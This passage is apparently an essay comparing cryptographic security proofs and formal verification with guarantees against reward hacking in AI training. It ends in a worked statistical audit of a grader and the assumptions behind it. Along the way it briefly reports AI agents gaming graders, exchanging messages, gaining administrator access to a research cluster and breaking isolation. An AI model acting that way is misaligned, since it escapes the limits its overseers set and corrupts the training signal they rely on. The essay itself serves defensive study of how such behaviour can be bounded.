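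Proof assistants now check many of the proofs. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, compares two programs, typically a security game played with the real scheme and the same game played with an ideal one. *Scratchy* (2026) tests how well language models write such proofs. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol began with the same steps as the official proof but never stated the condition that must hold between the two programs on every pass through a loop, so EasyCrypt rejected the attempt. With guidance from the paper's method, the same model stated the condition and the proof passed. Many of the roughly 200 remaining failures were more trivial, including 30 syntax errors and 30 rewriting commands that had nothing to rewrite.

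The largest such proof for a messaging app covers Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved properties of Signal's reference code as compiled for ARM processors, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, namely the specifications and a description of what each processor instruction does. A reviewer therefore has to read about 500 pages, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

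As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work goes into those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of Anthropic's own software packages into Lean and produced 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the model also wrote the specification. Both work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts, but the Lean "proof" that 1 + 0 = 0 suggests that they are right.

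Researchers mostly analysed earlier versions of TLS after engineers had deployed them. For TLS 1.3, the standards body published 28 drafts over four years and asked cryptographers to attack them. In 2016 Cas Cremers and others found that an attacker could impersonate a client under one proposed extension, and the designers changed it before anybody depended on it. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that this analysis had missed. If two devices share a key and each can act as both client and server, an attacker can reflect one device's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself. The existing proofs had not covered a device in both roles.

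The American standards institute NIST also runs public competitions, in which anybody may submit a scheme and try to break the others. Its competition for schemes meant to resist quantum computers began with 69 submissions. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered SIKE keys, another leading candidate's, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE relied on a problem that researchers had believed for eleven years to be hard. No proof was wrong, and only a determined attempt to solve the problem could have shown that it was easy.

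### The dispute over security proofs

The Goldwasser–Micali proof is a reduction that covers every feasible program that plays the game, including programs nobody has thought of. Some experts still doubt that such proofs are worth so much effort. Donald Davies, a pioneer of computer networks, thought them pointless because designers can show only that a scheme resists the attacks they know about. His objection is right only for attacks that do not follow the rules of the game.

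Koblitz and Menezes, the most persistent critics, call "provable security" an oxymoron. One of their cases is Bluetooth, which lets two nearby devices agree on a secret key in roughly this way:

1. Each device picks a secret number, multiplies a public point on a curve by it, and sends the other device the result, a point with coordinates x and y.
2. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both arrive at the same point, and its x-coordinate is the key.
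3. Each displays six digits computed from the two x-coordinates it has seen and some random numbers. The owner confirms that the displays match, which is supposed to rule out an impostor in between.

Yehuda Lindell published a proof of this method in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by changing both y-coordinates to 0 in transit. The displays still match because they do not depend on y. Multiplying a point with y = 0 by any even number gives the curve's equivalent of zero. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time, and in many implementations both devices then compute a key of 0, which the attacker knows. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and assumed that the six digits were computed from both coordinates. If they had been, the displays would almost certainly have differed.

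Koblitz and Menezes argue that proofs can also do harm. When Hugo Krawczyk redesigned a protocol, he dropped a check of the other side's public key because the security proof did not seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack, and some versions of the new protocol were open to it. Koblitz and Menezes also worry that the word "proof" leads outsiders to expect certainty and discourages them from reading further, so they would prefer "argument".

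Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in a 2006 essay that accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding theoretical research. Jonathan Katz, the co-author of a standard textbook, called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote this remark with approval. They accept that proofs force authors to be precise and let testers concentrate on attacks that the theorem leaves open, and that a failed attempt at a proof may point to a real weakness. In *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, a defender of proofs on a cryptography mailing list argues similarly that formal proofs do not show that a protocol is secure, but do show that particular known attacks will fail, and that researchers can add to the list of properties as they learn what to require.

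The two sides therefore agree on most of what a proof establishes. They disagree about whether a failure outside the model counts against the method, and about what to tell people who will never read the proof. The defenders have the better case on the first question, since it took a proof in a wider model to show that SSH's counter mode was sound. The critics are right on the second, and people who verify software have begun to agree with them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software". Anyone who receives a bug report can reproduce the bug, whereas a claim about all cases depends on definitions that few people check. Reviewers used to rely on the reputation of the researchers, who had spent years on each proof and would not have wasted that time on a trivial property. That no longer works when an AI system can produce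 the proof. Keles proposes that people say which properties of a program they have verified, and list what they trust and what they have left unproven.

### What carries over to reward hacking

Numerical bounds carry over easily. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues and the safe-horizon formula already produce numbers, but developers still lack trustworthy measurements to use as inputs.

Attacker models would take more work to standardize. Cryptographers have agreed names for theirs, so a reader who learns that a scheme resists "chosen-ciphertext attack" knows what the attacker may do. Papers on reward hacking tend to define their own settings. A shared scale could start with a single agent that knows the grading code, then allow several agents to exchange messages, and then allow them to write to the computer that runs the grader. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 were at the second level,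 and came close to the third after they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

In principle, a developer could also let outside researchers analyze the grader and the training environment before a large run. Secrecy is a weak reason to refuse, since a guarantee has to assume that the agent knows the grading code. Instead of holding a public competition, developers could pay people to fool a grader, or train a model solely to do so, and report how much effort was spent without finding an exploit.

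A report that attacks on a grader have failed would be weaker evidence than the same report about a mathematical problem such as factoring. A large team factored a 129-digit number in 1994, and by 2020 the record was 250 digits, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Everyone who works on factoring attacks the same problem, so each attempt that falls short is evidence for the security of every scheme that relies on it. Graders change from one training run to the next, so a failed attack on one is poor evidence about another.

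| In cryptography | Nearest counterpart for reward hacking | Weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | A training run of a stated size will not find an exploit in this grader | Every grader needs its own evidence, and a more capable model may overturn it |
| The secret is a key or a bit | A written rule for which answers count as exploits | People have to interpret the rule |
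| A limit on the attacker's computing time | A limit on how far training may move from the base policy | It must cover every task on which the policy will run |
| A longer key | Milder optimisation, or more checking | The first sacrifices performance, the second costs labour |

The first two rows matter most. An encryption scheme protects something its designers can define exactly, and it relies on an assumption that outsiders have spent decades trying to refute. A guarantee about "what the designers want" has neither an exact definition nor an assumption tested that way.

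There are also reasons for optimism. A cryptographer has to withstand unknown attackers, but a developer runs the process that produces the hacking, and can record every attempt, stop, return to an earlier copy of the network and change the reward. Some guarantees also need no hardness assumption. For example, a quantilizer's limit on accidents follows from counting, and the developer can estimate how often the base policy has accidents by sampling from it.

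Much of what surrounds a model is also ordinary software with exact requirements. People can write down properties such as "no message from one agent reaches another" and "the grader's files do not change during a run", and failures of isolation played a part in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents. Proofs of such properties used to be too expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since a model's invalid proofs do no harm if a checker rejects them all. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. The kernel bugs of 2026 showed that this was too confident, but the cost forecast has held up well.

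### The proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a verification company. The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software to find bugs. Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that pass arbitrary data to some of its functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about every input, and Claude tried to prove each statement.

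EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs from 123 libraries, the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the program). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

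The limits are part of the claim, and each tells a user of the library what remains open:

| Limit in the claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 239 named test programs | Functions that those programs never call |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger files |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for a phone or laptop |
| A single thread | Errors that arise when several threads share data |
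| A model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Bugs in Linux itself, and behaviour with a different amount of memory |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results |

Within these limits the claim is strong. A similar claim about lean-zip's archive reader would have been false, and trying to prove it would have revealed the bug that crashed the reader. Because these proofs concern the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, but as Keles notes, people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux.

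The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants a similar proof about a grader. A program that ignores its input and stops at once satisfies the no-crash property. So does a grader that gives every answer full marks, unless an assertion forbids it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors of this kind, where software runs smoothly but breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that those failures never occur does not rule them out.

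Anthropic is also publishing the specifications that Claude could not prove, along with previously unpublished trusted components, and has invited others to check the work. Readers can see where the method failed as well as where it succeeded, which is rare in papers on reward hacking.

### A worked audit

A developer could write a promise about reward hacking in the same style. Suppose a base policy solves programming tasks and a grader scores its answers. Before any optimisation, people draw 3,000 tasks at random, check one of the policy's answers to each against a written description of what counts as an exploit, and find no exploits.

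Exploits may still exist even if none appear in 3,000 sampled answers. If a share p of the base policy's answers are exploits, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is about 5 percent when p is 0.1 percent and lower when p is higher, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is 0.1 percent. By the *rule of three*, the limit after n samples with no exploits is about 3/n.

The developer now keeps only the top 10 percent of answers by the grader's score. By the quantilizer bound, exploits become at most ten times as common, so they make up at most 1 percent of the remaining answers. The same limit applies if the developer instead draws ten answers to each task and returns the highest-scoring one. The returned answer can be an exploit only if at least one of the ten is, and the chance of that is at most 10 × 0.1 percent, or 1 percent.

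The developer could instead have checked 300 of the selected answers directly. Finding no exploits among them would have given the same limit of 1 percent with a tenth of the labour. But selection favours answers that look good, and a person may miss the same exploits that the grader missed. The base policy's answers haven't been through this grader's selection, so people are more likely to recognise the exploits among them. One audit of the base policy also covers any grader the developer tries later.

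The calculation is easy to upset:

| What goes wrong | Limit after selection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| Checkers miss half of the exploits | 2% |
| Checkers miss nine exploits in ten | 10% |
| The 3,000 answers come from only 30 tasks | 95% |
| The agent selects the top tenth at each of two steps | 10% |
| The agent selects the top tenth at each of three or more steps | None |
| Checkers cannot recognise some kind of exploit at all | None for that kind |

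If checkers miss half of the exploits at random, a clean audit shows only that the exploits they would catch make up less than 0.1 percent of answers, so the total may be as high as 0.2 percent before selection and 2 percent after it. The bound is even weaker in the case of the 30 tasks if whether an answer is an exploit depends entirely on the task, for instance because some tasks leave the solution in a readable file. A hundred answers to one task then give no more information than one answer, so the audit has in effect 30 samples, and the rate before selection may be as high as 9.5 percent.

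If the developer selects at every step instead of among complete answers, the factors of 10 multiply, so over 100 steps a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The limit of 0.1 percent is useless after three steps, because 1,000 times 0.1 percent is 100 percent. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, the developer could cap the increase in any action's probability at 2.3 percent of its original value per step.

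The tasks can also change. Suppose the base policy cheats on 5 percent of very hard tasks and never on others, and 1 percent of the audited tasks are very hard. Its overall cheating rate in the audit is 0.05 percent, well within the limit. If customers later bring only very hard tasks, the rate is 5 percent before selection and may be close to 50 percent afterwards.

### The promise and its assumptions

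The result of the audit fits into one sentence:

*With 95 percent confidence, if the system draws ten complete answers from base policy B to each task from collection T and returns the one that grader G scores highest, at most 1 percent of the answers it returns will be exploits as defined in document D.*

The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate in the base policy is above 0.1 percent, an audit of this size will come out clean less than 5 percent of the time. The sentence has these assumptions:

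| Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The 3,000 tasks are a random sample from T, with one answer to each | Let an outsider draw the sample |
| Tasks in use resemble those in T | Compare the two regularly, and audit rare or hard kinds of task separately |
| Checkers recognise every exploit defined in D | Mix known exploits in with the answers without telling the checkers |
| B behaves in use as it did in the audit, with no new tools, information or contact with other agents | Take the audited answers from ordinary use, and have testers try to break the isolation |
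| The system selects among ten complete answers, and nothing interferes with the drawing or scoring | Verify the selection code and compare it with the records |
| The developer did not repeat the audit until it came out clean | Announce each audit in advance and publish every result |

Some of these tests change the limit. If the checkers find all 50 planted exploits, they probably catch at least 93 percent of exploits of that kind. Allowing for the exploits they may miss, and for the chance that either estimate is wrong, raises the limit from 1 percent to 1.3 percent. If the checkers find one genuine exploit among the 3,000 answers, the limit rises to 1.6 percent. The last row of the table matters because a base policy whose true rate is 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single audit, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

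The promise doesn't cover how good the answers are, and 1 percent may be far too high. A system that returns a million answers a day could return 10,000 exploits a day and still keep the promise. To promise one in 10,000 instead, the developer would need 300,000 clean answers from the base policy. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

The guarantee also does not cover a network trained to imitate the selected answers. At most 1 percent of the training examples are exploits, but the network is a new policy and may behave differently from its examples, so a guarantee about it requires a separate audit. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, 1 percent was enough for reward hacking to return and spread during later reinforcement learning.
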